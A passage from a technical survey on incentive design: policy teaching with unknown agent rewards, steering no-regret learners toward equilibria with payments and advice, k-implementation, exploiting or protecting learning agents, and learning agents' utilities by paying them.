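Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. After a failed attempt, the surviving candidates form a convex set that doesn't contain the centroid. Some flat cut through the centroid therefore has all the survivors on one side, so the attempt has ruled out at least 37% of the volume. The guaranteed share is less than half because a solid can taper. If you cut a triangle through its centroid, parallel to the base, the tip contains only 4/9 of the area. For a cone, this fraction falls towards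 1/e as the number of dimensions grows.

At most 63% of the volume therefore survives each failed attempt. From this, Zhang and Parkes derive an upper bound on the number of rounds:

|S| × log_b(R_max / δ), where b = 1 / (1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58.

|S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest absolute value a reward can have. With ten states, an R_max of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, the bound is about 163 rounds. Halving the margin adds only about 15 more. If the designer guesses arbitrarily, the only guarantee is the number of small regions that fit in the space, which in this case is a number with 33 digits.

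Calculating the centroid exactly is intractable when there are many states. The average of a random sample of candidates is nearly as good, but the number of steps needed to find it grows with the sixth power of the number of states, or about a trillion for 100 states. Zhang and Parkes therefore also propose a faster rule of thumb. The designer picks a guess far from the edges of the candidate set and payments that would make the target policy best by a wide margin. They tested this in a simulated advertising network, where an advertiser wanted a publisher to arrange a website's links in a certain way. The search took around 10 rounds on average with up to 100 states.

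That is far fewer than the bound, which is over 1,600 rounds for 100 states with the settings above. But a simulation like this mainly tests the speed of the search, and a real publisher might not plan perfectly or respond consistently. An advertiser also wouldn't normally see what the publisher would do in every state, as the basic method requires. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extended the method to designers who see only part of the agent's policy, and to designers who care about only part of it.

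### Paying less than the first offer that works

The search stops at the first incentive that works, even if a smaller one would do. In the task example, the designer pays slightly over 0.6 for something that costs the agent 0.55. The overpayment hardly matters for one task, but over thousands it may be worth looking for a lower price.

Suppose each task is worth 1 to the designer. If the designer offers 0.5 and the agent refuses, the designer loses the 0.4 it would have gained by paying 0.6. If the agent accepts, the designer saves only 0.1 on that task, plus the same amount on every later one. Economists have studied the same problem for sellers who don't know what a buyer will pay. In *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe the principle behind the best solution, which is that a refusal should narrow the range a lot because it loses the designer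 so much, while an acceptance can narrow it a little. The designer might therefore lower its offer in steps of 0.04. If the agent accepts 0.56 and refuses 0.52, that single refusal leaves a range of 0.04, whereas a refusal at 0.5 would have left a range of 0.1.

The designer's own regret is the total amount it loses compared with a designer who knew the cost from the start. With the best pricing strategy, regret over T rounds grows in proportion to log log T, so it barely increases once T is large.

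Feng and colleagues prove that this can fail when the agent has a third option and the jobs on offer change from round to round. In their model, the designer pays the agent a share of the value it produces. The agent can do nothing, do a job whose cost the designer knows, or do one whose cost the designer doesn't know. The designer wants to find the share at which the agent would prefer the unknown job to doing nothing, but the agent may respond to that share by taking the known job, which reveals little about the unknown one. The designer can't raise the pay for the unknown job alone, because the same share applies to both. In the worst case, regret grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of rounds, so 10,000 times as many rounds means at least ten times the regret.

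Other work includes the cost of incentives in the search from the start. *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012) aims to minimise the designer's spending over time, and the designer may not need to identify the agent's reward fully to do this. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) considers an agent that has one of a finite number of known reward functions. It looks for a sequence of offers that gets the agent to a target state whichever function it has, at the lowest worst-case cost.

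### When there is no fixed target

So far we have assumed that the designer knows which policy it wants. Often it knows only how much it values different outcomes, and wants to induce the best policy it can within its budget. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, prove that this problem is NP-hard even if the designer knows the agent's reward.

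The difficulty is the same as in packing a bag of limited capacity. Suppose the designer has a budget of 10 and there are three jobs. The first costs the agent 6 and is worth 9 to the designer, and the other two each cost 5 and are worth 6. The first job offers the best value for money, but paying for it leaves too little for either of the others. The designer does better to pay for the other two, which are worth 12 together. With 40 jobs, there are over a trillion possible combinations.

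Zhang and Parkes found exact solutions for small problems by mixed integer programming, a form of linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. In their test problem, a child walking home from school would rather go to the park. The incentives available to the parents were usually enough to get the child home after a visit to the park, but rarely enough to make the child skip the park. On a desktop computer of the time, a problem with 16 states took about 20 seconds to solve, and one with 20 states took four to seven minutes.

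When the parents don't know the child's preferences, they have to adapt the search. If the child behaves as predicted, the parents' guess remains possible, but they might still be able to afford incentives that produce a better policy. They therefore record the best result so far and consider only reward functions that would allow a better one. The best rule for choosing guesses took fewer than seven rounds on average, including those needed to confirm that no further improvement was possible. These averages came from ten random examples per setting, each with at most 16 states.

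Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* that a good approximation is possible in some cases. They give an efficient method for tree-shaped problems, in which the agent can reach each state from only one earlier state. If the designer slightly exceeds its budget, say by 1%, it can do at least as well as the best solution within the budget. They give a similar guarantee for problems with a fixed number of steps and no randomness. Both methods require the designer to know the agent's reward.

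A designer may also care only that the agent avoids certain actions. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study this problem for a designer who can raise or lower rewards and wants to change them as little as possible. Finding the smallest change is computationally harder than when imposing a complete policy, because the designer must also choose which acceptable policy to induce. If an agent has two permitted actions in each of 20 states, there are over a million such policies. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even finding a roughly optimal change is NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then deal with each state separately.

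For the general case, they propose a local search. It starts with the permitted policy that performs best, forbids one of its actions, and checks whether the best remaining policy gives a better balance of cost and performance. In one test, the designer wanted to keep an agent off the grass. The best permitted policy took a detour to the agent's usual goal, but the search found that redirecting the agent to another goal cost less. The combined measure of cost and performance, where lower is better, fell from 9.46 to 7.92.

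Reward design can also help an agent learn its task faster. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) develops rewards for this purpose, set by a teacher who already knows the best policy. The teacher adapts some of these rewards to what the learner currently does. Policy teaching, by contrast, uses rewards to get an agent to do something it would not otherwise choose.

### The general framework

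Zhang and colleagues' general approach (2009) uses the same search logic but allows any kind of environment, agent and change. The two examples fit this framework as follows.

| Component | Single task | Policy teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The current offer | The states, the effects of actions and the current payments |
| Agent's private parameters, θ | The cost of the task | The reward for each state |
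| Agent function, f | Accept if the offer exceeds the cost | Follow the policy with the highest total of rewards and payments |
| Admissible changes | Offers up to 0.8 | Payments of zero or more, within the spending limit |
| Goal | The agent does the task | The agent follows the target policy |

The goal can also be a score, in which case the designer searches for the highest score it can reach. Say scores run from 0 to 100. The designer starts with a threshold of about 50. It picks a value of θ for which some admissible change would reach the threshold, makes that change, and observes the score. If the score falls short, the designer discards that θ and tries another. If the score is high enough, it raises the threshold, and if it runs out of candidates, it lowers the threshold. With 1,000 possible values of θ, the designer gets within one point of the best achievable score in at most 1,007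 rounds. Seven of these rounds are for changing the threshold, and the rest are for eliminating candidates.

When θ can vary continuously, Zhang and colleagues again need a margin, so they guarantee a result close to the best one that would still hold if θ changed slightly. Guessing the centroid of the remaining candidates keeps the number of rounds low, provided those candidates always form a convex set. Zhang and colleagues show that they do when the agent minimises linear costs, as in many routing and production problems, and the designer wants a specific decision and can alter some of the costs.

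The same reasoning applies if the designer removes an action or rearranges a website instead of paying. But Zhang and Parkes note that the designer must be able to predict how the change will affect the environment, and that working out which environments would induce a given policy may take much more computation than working out payments. *Social Environment Design* (2024) extends the idea to economic policy for many agents and lets participants vote on the designer's objectives.

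### Which assumptions matter most

The search is fast because the designer permanently discards every candidate that conflicts with a response, but this also means it can fail if the agent's preferences change. Suppose the agent accepts 0.6 for the task, and its cost then rises from 0.55 to 0.65. If the designer offers 0.6 again, the agent refuses, and no single cost fits all of its answers. A designer who follows the procedure literally will conclude that no admissible offer works, although 0.7 would. A single mistake by the agent can have the same effect.

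A designer can cope with noisy responses by estimating the agents' preferences statistically. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) does this for several agents, each of which chooses an amount, such as how much electricity to use. Each agent's costs are private and can depend on what the others do. The designer alternates between varying the payments to learn about these costs and calculating payments from its current estimates. The error in the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it. The designer's average loss per round, measured as a squared difference from the best social cost, also falls to zero. The method assumes that the agents' underlying costs are fixed, that the designer knows their general mathematical form, and that the agents respond to every new set of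 payments by playing the resulting equilibrium.

Learning can become impractical when the designer faces an agent with different preferences in each round. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, study a designer who commits to a strategy in each round and sees only the action of an agent whose preferences, or type, are drawn at random. They construct games in which only a tiny set of strategies benefits the designer and all the others produce identical observations, so the designer can only search one small region after another. If the agents' utilities are stored as 32-bit numbers, this can take on the order of 2⁶⁴ rounds. If the designer also learns each agent's type after the round, its average regret falls to zero. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*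 (2025) finds a similar contrast when an adversary chooses which agent arrives. A designer who doesn't know in advance how the agents behave may keep losing at a constant rate, while one who knows the possible behaviours can reduce its average loss to zero.

Finally, the designer treats every response as sincere, which is reasonable only if the agent is myopic. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) explains that a designer who experiments before settling on an incentive can do well against a myopic agent, but a forward-looking agent may profit by misleading the designer during the experiments.

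## How can payments steer several agents that are still learning?

Policy teaching works on one agent that already knows how to get what it wants. More often, a designer faces several agents that are still learning and adjusting to one another. We assume for now that the designer knows the agents' utilities, but knows nothing about their learning algorithms except that they are no-regret. Many patterns of play are still possible under this assumption, including some that are bad for everyone.

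### Why learning can settle on a bad equilibrium

The standard example is the stag hunt. Two agents each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| A hunts hare | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Like the choice between a joint project and working alone, this game has two equilibria, one in which both agents hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Stag is the better choice only if the other agent hunts stag more than half the time. Suppose both agents use multiplicative weights and start out hunting stag with probability 0.4. Stag then earns 0.4 on average and hare earns 0.5, so both shift towards hare. This makes stag even less rewarding, so they keep shifting until they hunt hare nearly every time. If both had started at 0.6, they would have shifted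 towards stag instead.

No-regret agents can still settle into the worse equilibrium. While the other agent hunts hare, hunting hare is the best single action, so an agent in that equilibrium has no regret. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) simulated a version of the game from four starting points. The agents reached the better equilibrium only from the starting point already close to it.

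### The steering problem

Zhang and colleagues ask whether a designer can use payments to move such agents to an equilibrium of its choice. They call this the *steering problem*. The agents play the same game for T rounds. In each round, the designer commits to paying each agent an amount that depends on how everyone plays. As in policy teaching, payments can't be negative, but here they also can't exceed a cap, P. The agents then play, and the payments count towards the payoffs used to calculate their regret. The designer knows the game, the target equilibrium and an upper limit on each agent's total regret.

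As T grows, the designer must bring both the average payment per round and the *directness gap* to zero. Without the limit on payments, the problem would be trivial, because the designer could pay the agents to do anything. The directness gap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the difference between how often an outcome occurs and how often it would occur at the target. If the target is for the agents to always hunt stag together and they do so in 90% of rounds, the gap is 0.1 for that outcome plus 0.1 for all the others combined, or 0.2.

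In the stag hunt, the designer can pay an agent a bonus of 0.1 whenever it hunts stag, and another 0.5 if the other agent hunts hare. Agent A then receives the following totals:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| A hunts hare | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hunting stag is now *strictly dominant*, meaning that it is better whatever the other agent does. The compensation of 0.5 removes the risk of hunting stag alone, but once both agents hunt stag, the designer has to pay only the bonus.

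How quickly this works depends on the agents' regret. Each time an agent hunts hare, it loses at least 0.1 compared with hunting stag. If its total regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, it can hunt hare in at most 1,000 of those rounds. On average, the designer therefore pays each agent at most 0.1 a round in bonuses and 0.05 in compensation.

A smaller bonus costs less but allows more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues balance the two by shrinking the bonus as the number of rounds, T, grows. If total regret grows with the square root of T, the best choice of bonus makes both the average payment and the directness gap fall in proportion to T^(−1/4). Over 100 million rounds, the designer in the example could set the bonus at 0.01. Each agent would then hunt hare at most 1% of the time, and the average payment would be at most 0.015.

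In one-shot games with utilities between 0 and 1, the general rule is to pay each agent that plays its part in the target a small bonus, plus 1 if anyone else departs from the target. The formula doesn't contain the agents' exact utilities, but the designer needs them to know whether the target is an equilibrium. A designer who lacks them has to learn them as well as steer the agents.

### k-implementation

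The idea of influencing agents with promises that rarely have to be kept is older than the steering problem. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, consider an interested party that can't change the rules of a game, forbid actions or fine anyone. It can only promise payments, which the agents trust it to make. A *k-implementation* is a set of promises that leads the agents to a desired outcome and costs the party at most k when they reach it. This assumes only that the agents avoid *dominated* actions, meaning those for which some other action always does at least as well and sometimes does better.

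In their example, two agents choose between a fast service and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast service gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow service gets 4. If they share a service, each gets half that amount. The interested party wants them to choose different services, so it promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast service and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first agent now does best with the fast service and the second with the slow one, so they choose different services and the party pays nothing.

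Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cheapest way to implement an outcome z costs

k(z) = Σᵢ max [uᵢ(another action, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)],

where the maximum is over all of agent i's actions, including its action in z, and z₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions in z. The cost is what each agent could gain by departing from z alone, added up over the agents. It is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium.

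This is why designers steer agents toward equilibria. In the search-service game, an agent gains 2 by flooding while the other holds back, so a designer who can't impose charges would have to pay each agent 2 in every round to keep both holding back.

The bonus that steering adds to k-implementation rules out ties, as the margin ε did in policy teaching. The stag hunt has no tie at the target, so the designer could drop the bonus and promise 0.6 instead of 0.5 to an agent that hunts stag alone.

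### Why a fixed total budget fails

Even when the average payment per round approaches zero, the total can keep growing. In the example, the total is up to 1,500 per agent over 10,000 rounds and up to 1.5 million per agent over 100 million rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed total budget, steering can fail if the game lasts long enough.

The same argument works in the stag hunt. Suppose the designer has 100 to spend, and both agents hunt hare in every round where that is still an equilibrium. To break the equilibrium, the designer must offer one agent more than 0.5 for hunting stag alone. That agent then hunts stag, the other hunts hare, and the designer has to pay. The designer can afford this fewer than 200 times, after which both agents hunt hare in every round. They have no regret from the rounds when both hunt hare and only a limited amount from the others, so they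 count as no-regret learners.

Few real agents would behave this way, and a designer who knew their algorithm could rule it out. But a guarantee that covers every no-regret learner has to cover these agents too.

### Sequential games and the path of play

Steering is harder when agents make a series of moves. The designer may see only the moves the agents actually made (the path of play), not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues show that in that case, no fixed cap on payments is high enough to steer agents in every game.

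The proof uses a larger stag hunt. Suppose ten agents each choose stag or hare without knowing which of 11 equally likely situations they are in. In each of the first ten, a different agent acts alone and gets 0.5 for hare and nothing for stag. In the eleventh, the agents hunt together, choosing one after another from a random starting point. If all choose stag, each gets 1, but the first to choose hare ends the hunt and everyone gets nothing. Everyone choosing stag is the best equilibrium, but everyone choosing hare is also an equilibrium.

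Suppose everyone chooses hare, and the designer wants one agent to switch to stag. An agent that switches loses 0.5 whenever it is alone. The designer could pay it more than 0.5 for choosing stag alone, but lone agents also choose stag at the target, so these payments would continue there. If the designer stopped them, the agents might go back to hare. The designer could instead pay the agent when it starts a joint hunt by choosing stag and the next agent chooses hare. This never happens at the target, so these payments would end there. For now, though, it happens only a tenth as often as the agent being alone, so the payment has to exceed 5. With 100 agents, it would have to exceed 50.

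If the designer could see whole strategies, it could pay a lone agent for choosing stag only while the others' strategies were to choose hare. If it sees only the path of play, it can still succeed by letting the cap on payments grow with T. It pays every agent a small bonus when they all follow the target, and makes a large payment to those who followed it when another agent did not. The large payments become rare enough that the average payment falls towards zero, though slowly.

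| Game | What the designer sees | Cap on payments | Bound on average payment | Rounds needed to cut this bound to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Actions | Fixed | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Sequential | Whole strategies | Fixed | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Sequential | Path of play | Grows as T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | 100 million times as many |

The table leaves out factors that depend on the game and assumes that regret grows with the square root of T. The bounds are for the worst case, so actual agents may reach the target outcome much sooner.

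### Mixed equilibria and advice

In the targets so far, each agent takes a definite action. In a *mixed* equilibrium, agents randomise, and payments alone may not be enough to steer them there. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two agents that each choose A or B, gaining 1 if they match and losing 1 if they don't. A third agent makes no choice and loses 10 whenever the first two match. In the best equilibrium for the group, the first two choose at random, so they match only half the time.

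Without payments, the two agents could match in every round. To rule this out, the designer has to make both ways of matching unattractive, which means paying at least 2 when the agents mismatch. But the target requires a mismatch in half of all rounds, so the payments never shrink to zero.

The designer can solve this problem with advice, by tossing a separate coin for each agent and privately recommending A or B. When one agent is told to choose A, the other is still equally likely to be told A or B, so the first loses nothing by obeying. Following the advice is a definite strategy, so the designer can steer the agents to it as before, with a small bonus to break the tie. The same method works for all *Bayes-correlated equilibria*, a broad class that includes correlated equilibria such as the mediator's scheme for two agents approaching a shared resource.

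How much the designer must pay depends partly on how freely it can adjust. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) studies a designer who commits to payments and signals before learning the state of the world, and finds that the designer must in general keep paying a constant amount per round.

The designer also needs a target equilibrium, but finding the best one in a large game in advance can take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues give a method that computes it during play. The average payments, the gap from the target and the gap from the best achievable result all fall as T^(−1/6). They left open whether this was possible in sequential games when the designer sees only the path of play. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) has since shown that it is, even with unknown utilities, for agents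 that learn separately in each context the designer sets up.

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the method that uses only the path of play on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, a two-by-two version of Battleship, a game between a smuggler and a sheriff, and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. All the agents used CFR+, a no-regret algorithm developed for poker. The designer computed the target in advance, gave advice and made no payments in the first ten rounds.

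The settings that the theory recommends were too extreme to be practical, so the experimenters fixed the cap and adjusted the bonus according to how far the agents still were from the target. They tried caps of one, two, four and eight times a base amount. Steering moved the agents towards the target in all four games, and in most cases a small cap was enough for them to reach it exactly after a finite number of rounds. Higher caps worked faster but cost more. The speed is encouraging, but the agents shared one well-behaved algorithm and the designer knew their utilities perfectly, neither of which is true in a market with many owners.

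In three of the games, the target was the equilibrium with the highest total utility. In poker, one player's gain is another's loss, so the target was the equilibrium best for player 1. The method works equally well for either target. It guarantees that no agent could do better if it alone departed from the target, but an agent might prefer a different equilibrium.

### How a designer can exploit learning agents

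A self-interested designer can also profit from the way agents learn. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer that uses a *mean-based* algorithm. Such an algorithm almost never picks an action whose total earnings so far are clearly below another's. Many common no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based.

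In the example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer knows the current value and keeps a separate record for each value. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 a round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

Suppose instead that the seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 for the rest. Buying has paid off at every value during the free period, so the buyer keeps buying when the price rises. At a value of 0.25, it gained 0.25 each time and now loses 0.75, so its accumulated gain runs out after 200 more rounds and it stops buying at that value. At a value of 0.5, it gained 0.5 each time and now loses 0.5, so it buys until the end. The seller earns 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when it buys half the time, for a total of 400 instead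 of 300.

The buyer has no significant regret. At a value of 0.5 it ends with nothing, the same as if it had never bought. With a more elaborate scheme, the seller can collect almost the full value of the items, about 600. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

The trick relies on a buyer that will pay more than the item is worth to it. A buyer that never bids above its value is safer, but the seller in the example can still earn 350 by lowering the minimum price after a third of the rounds.

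*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) analyses how much a designer can earn in games generally. It compares these earnings with the *Stackelberg value*, the most the designer could earn by committing to one strategy before the other player chooses. Under mild conditions, the designer can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner. Against a mean-based learner, it can sometimes earn much more. In one example, the Stackelberg value is 0, but the designer earns about 1 per round by switching its action halfway through the game.

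### Which learning rules protect an agent

In that game, the agent can choose Left, Middle or Right. Over 1,000 rounds, the designer's first action leads the agent to choose Left for about 500 rounds, and the designer's second action then leads it to choose Right. Left earned almost nothing while the agent used it, and Right always earns nothing. Middle would have lost 1 in each of the first 500 rounds and gained 1 in each of the last 500. Always choosing Middle would therefore have earned zero in total, so the agent has almost no regret. But it would have earned 500 more if it had chosen Middle only in the rounds where it chose Right.

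*Swap regret* measures this kind of loss as how much more an agent would have earned if it had replaced every use of each action with the best substitute for that action. Deng and colleagues prove that a designer can't earn significantly more than the Stackelberg value per round from an agent whose average swap regret falls to zero. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions, and in games where the designer's and the agent's utilities always add up to the same amount. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), any no-regret algorithm that holds the designer to this limit, whatever the designer's utilities, must have average swap regret that falls to zero.

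The buyer needs a different comparison because its value changes. When its value was 0.5, it would have done better to act as it did at 0.25 and stop buying after round 800. Braverman and colleagues design an algorithm that has no regret about such alternatives, and prove that a seller facing it cannot earn more on average than by posting the best fixed price.

These protections have limits. Hartline points out that the designer's extra profit per round can take a very long time to disappear, and that games with private information or several stages require conditions stronger than vanishing swap regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies zero-sum games against a broad family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. It finds that a designer who knows the algorithm can typically extract a total surplus that grows with the square root of the number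 of rounds, even if the agent chooses its learning speed well. The surplus per round still falls to zero.

A designer can manipulate several agents together even if each is protected alone. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two agents each want to match the designer's choice, while the designer wants them to disagree with each other. The designer can manipulate the pair even though both have vanishing swap regret. Facing several learners can also hurt the designer, as in a two-learner game from *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) where the designer earns less than the Stackelberg value guaranteed against a single learner.

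The safest learning rule is not always the most profitable. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) consider two agents that both have vanishing swap regret. In almost every game whose only equilibria are mixed, at least one agent could earn significantly more by committing to a fixed strategy, as a Stackelberg leader would. Its owner therefore has a reason to replace the algorithm.

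## Can a designer steer agents without first knowing what they want?

The steering methods in the last section require the designer to know the agents' utilities, but in a market with many owners it usually doesn't. The designer could measure them by varying a payment until the agent switches actions. That works on an agent that responds only to the current offer, but a learning agent's choices also depend on past offers.

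### Why the search for a switching point fails

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B each round, and A is worth 0.3 more to it per round. It picks whichever action would have earned it more in total so far. The designer pays nothing for the first 100 rounds, which puts A ahead by 30. The designer then offers 0.5 per round for choosing B, which makes B better by 0.2 a round. The agent needs another 150 rounds to switch, so a designer who stops after 100 rounds of this offer will wrongly conclude that 0.5 is too little.

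Waiting longer doesn't always help. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent's regret can become negative, which means that it has earned more than it would have by repeating any single action. Suppose that without payment, A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0. The designer pays nothing for 100 rounds and then 0.6 for B for another 100, and the agent always picks the better action. It earns 30 and then 60, for a total of 90. Always choosing A or always choosing B would have earned 60, so the agent's regret is −30. If the payments then stop, the agent can choose B for 100 more rounds before its regret returns to zero. During those rounds it still counts as a no-regret learner, even though its choices suggest that it prefers B.

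### Learning utilities by paying

Zhang and colleagues' designer doesn't look for a switching point. It tries to make the agent's total reward, utility plus payment, as small as possible. The payments on offer must add up to the number of actions, so the designer can't simply pay nothing. It can only move payment from one action to another. With two actions, it starts by offering 1 for each and then updates the offers after every round:

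new payments = Π(old payments − η × the agent's probabilities)

Here η is a small step size, and Π gives the nearest payments that are between 0 and 2 and have the right sum. If η is 0.02 and the agent is certain to choose A, the payment for A falls to 0.99 and the payment for B rises to 1.01.

The payments balance at 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B. Both actions then give the agent the same total, and any further shift would make one of them better, so the agent would choose it. The 0.3 difference between the payments is the utility gap the designer wanted to know. In general, the payments settle at the negative of the agent's utilities plus a constant. The designer doesn't need to know the utilities in advance, because the update uses only the agent's behaviour.

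Individual payments may overshoot, since the agent can keep choosing A for a while after B has become better, but the average is still accurate. If the agent's utilities are shifted to average zero, A is worth 0.15 and B is worth −0.15. Had the designer offered 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B from the start, the agent would have received exactly 1 a round in utility plus payment. The designer's update rule is a no-regret algorithm, so the agent can't have received much more than 1 on average. The agent also has little regret, so neither action alone would have averaged more than 1 + s, for some small s. The average totals for the two actions must add up to 2, so neither can be below 1 − s. The average payments are therefore within s of 0.85 and 1.15, and s shrinks as the rounds accumulate.

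Halving the error in the designer's estimate of an agent's utilities takes about four times as many rounds. No method can do much better, because an agent that is allowed some regret can behave throughout as if its utilities were slightly different. If its total regret over T rounds can reach C√T, the designer needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds to learn its utilities to within ε. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 2,500 rounds.

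The measurements are also expensive. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the designer pays about 1 per round. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the total payment must grow in proportion to the number of rounds needed. In their example, one agent prefers an action that cancels the game for everybody else, so the designer has to pay that agent in every round to observe how the others play.

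### Using signals to study one agent at a time

With several agents, the value of an action to one agent depends on what the others do. The designer therefore fixes the others' actions while it studies one agent. It sends each of the others a private signal naming an action and pays that agent 2 for taking it. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, taking the named action is better by at least 1, whatever the other agents do. The agent under study gets a neutral signal and the shifting payments described above. The designer repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions.

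In the search-service game, a designer who only saw both agents flood couldn't tell what either would do if the other held back. Now the designer can pay B to hold back and measure A's response. Once the utilities are divided by 5 to bring them into range, A gains 0.4 by flooding when B holds back, so the payments to A settle at 0.8 for flooding and 1.2 for holding back. In the alternative game, where holding back was already an equilibrium, they would settle at 1.1 and 0.9. The designer still learns each agent's utilities only up to strategic equivalence.

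The number of rounds is polynomial in M, the number of combinations of actions, but M grows exponentially with the number of agents. A method that learns the whole game can't avoid this exponential growth, because each round may reveal only one combination. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a designer could steer agents without learning all their utilities.

### How much the designer can gain

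Once the designer has estimated the agents' utilities, it can choose an outcome and steer the agents towards it. Zhang and colleagues give the designer a utility of its own and measure success by that utility minus payments. Payments therefore no longer have to shrink to zero, as long as they raise the designer's utility by more than the amount paid.

The benchmark is the best *correlated equilibrium with payments*, a set of private recommendations and promised payments under which no agent gains by disobeying. Suppose the designer of the search service values mutual restraint at 6 and every other outcome at 0. As before, restraint costs the designer 2 per agent, or 4 in total, so it keeps 2. If it valued restraint at only 3, it would do better to let the agents flood.

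A designer can lower the cost of steering agents by making payments depend on its recommendations as well as on the agents' actions. Suppose two agents each choose X or Y. The first gains 1 if they differ, the second gains 1 if they match, and the designer must prevent both from choosing X. It can recommend the other three combinations equally often and pay the second agent 1 for choosing X when told to, which costs a third of a unit per round on average. If it paid for X regardless of the recommendation, the second agent would also be tempted to choose X when told to choose Y. Zhang and colleagues prove that no scheme whose payments ignore the recommendations costs as little.

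Even a designer who knows the game perfectly can't count on earning more than the benchmark in the long run, because some no-regret learners will keep it from doing so. Others, such as the mean-based buyers in the last section, may let it earn more. A designer who doesn't know the agents' utilities at first can still approach the benchmark. It learns the utilities to within some error ε, computes the best equilibrium for the estimated game, and adds slightly more than 2ε to each agent's payment in case the estimate is wrong. Its average shortfall per round is at most proportional to T^(−1/4), which approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows.

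*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) uses the same two stages for a principal and an agent who both learn in a Markov decision process, where the agent's actions also affect third parties. The principal first estimates which transfers would work, then applies them, and the average loss of social welfare falls to zero.

### Learn, compute, steer

In sequential games, the designer may see only the path of play. Yorulmaz and Başar show how it can still learn the agents' utilities and steer them. They again search for a switching point, but give every test a new *context*, a label that the agents see before they play. They assume that an agent learns separately in each context, so past payments don't affect how it plays in a new one.

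In the example with a gap of 0.3, the search begins with a range of 0 to 1 and tests payments for B of 0.25 and 0.75. If C = 1, each test lasts 256 rounds, and the agent's regret in each is at most 16. At 0.75, the agent loses 0.45 each time it chooses A, so it can do so at most 35 times. It therefore chooses B in more than three quarters of the rounds, which the designer takes as evidence that the payment is large enough. After allowing for regret, the designer concludes that the gap is at most 0.83. At 0.25, the two actions are worth nearly the same to the agent, so the result may be inconclusive. The two payments are far enough apart that at least one always gives a clear answer, and each pair of tests shrinks the range by at least a sixth.

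Sequential games add two difficulties. First, the agent may rarely reach the decision the designer wants to study. The bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the probability of reaching that decision, so studying a decision that arises 1% of the time could take 10,000 times as many rounds as one that always arises. Second, the designer can't see what the other agents would have done on paths that nobody took. Yorulmaz and Başar deal with this by raising the studied agent's payment whenever another agent departs from its assigned part, so that hidden departures can't make an alternative less attractive than it should be.

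The full method interleaves three activities:

1. **Learn.** About T^(3/4) of the T rounds are tests. That is 1,000 rounds out of 10,000, or a million out of 100 million. When the designer has estimated all the values it needs, it halves its target error and starts again.
2. **Compute.** The designer runs two no-regret algorithms of its own. One looks for recommendations that serve the designer, and the other looks for the most profitable way to disobey them, according to the latest estimates. The average recommendations approach the best equilibrium for the designer.
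3. **Steer.** In the remaining rounds, the designer gives each agent its recommendations one decision at a time. It pays them by the path-of-play method from the last section, with its small bonus and rare large payment.

With two agents and 100 million rounds, the bonus is 0.1 and the large payment is 160. Over T rounds, the gap between the agents' actual and intended play and the designer's shortfall from its best equilibrium both fall as T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Average payments fall more slowly, as T^(−1/8). The method must also consider every complete plan the agents could follow, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

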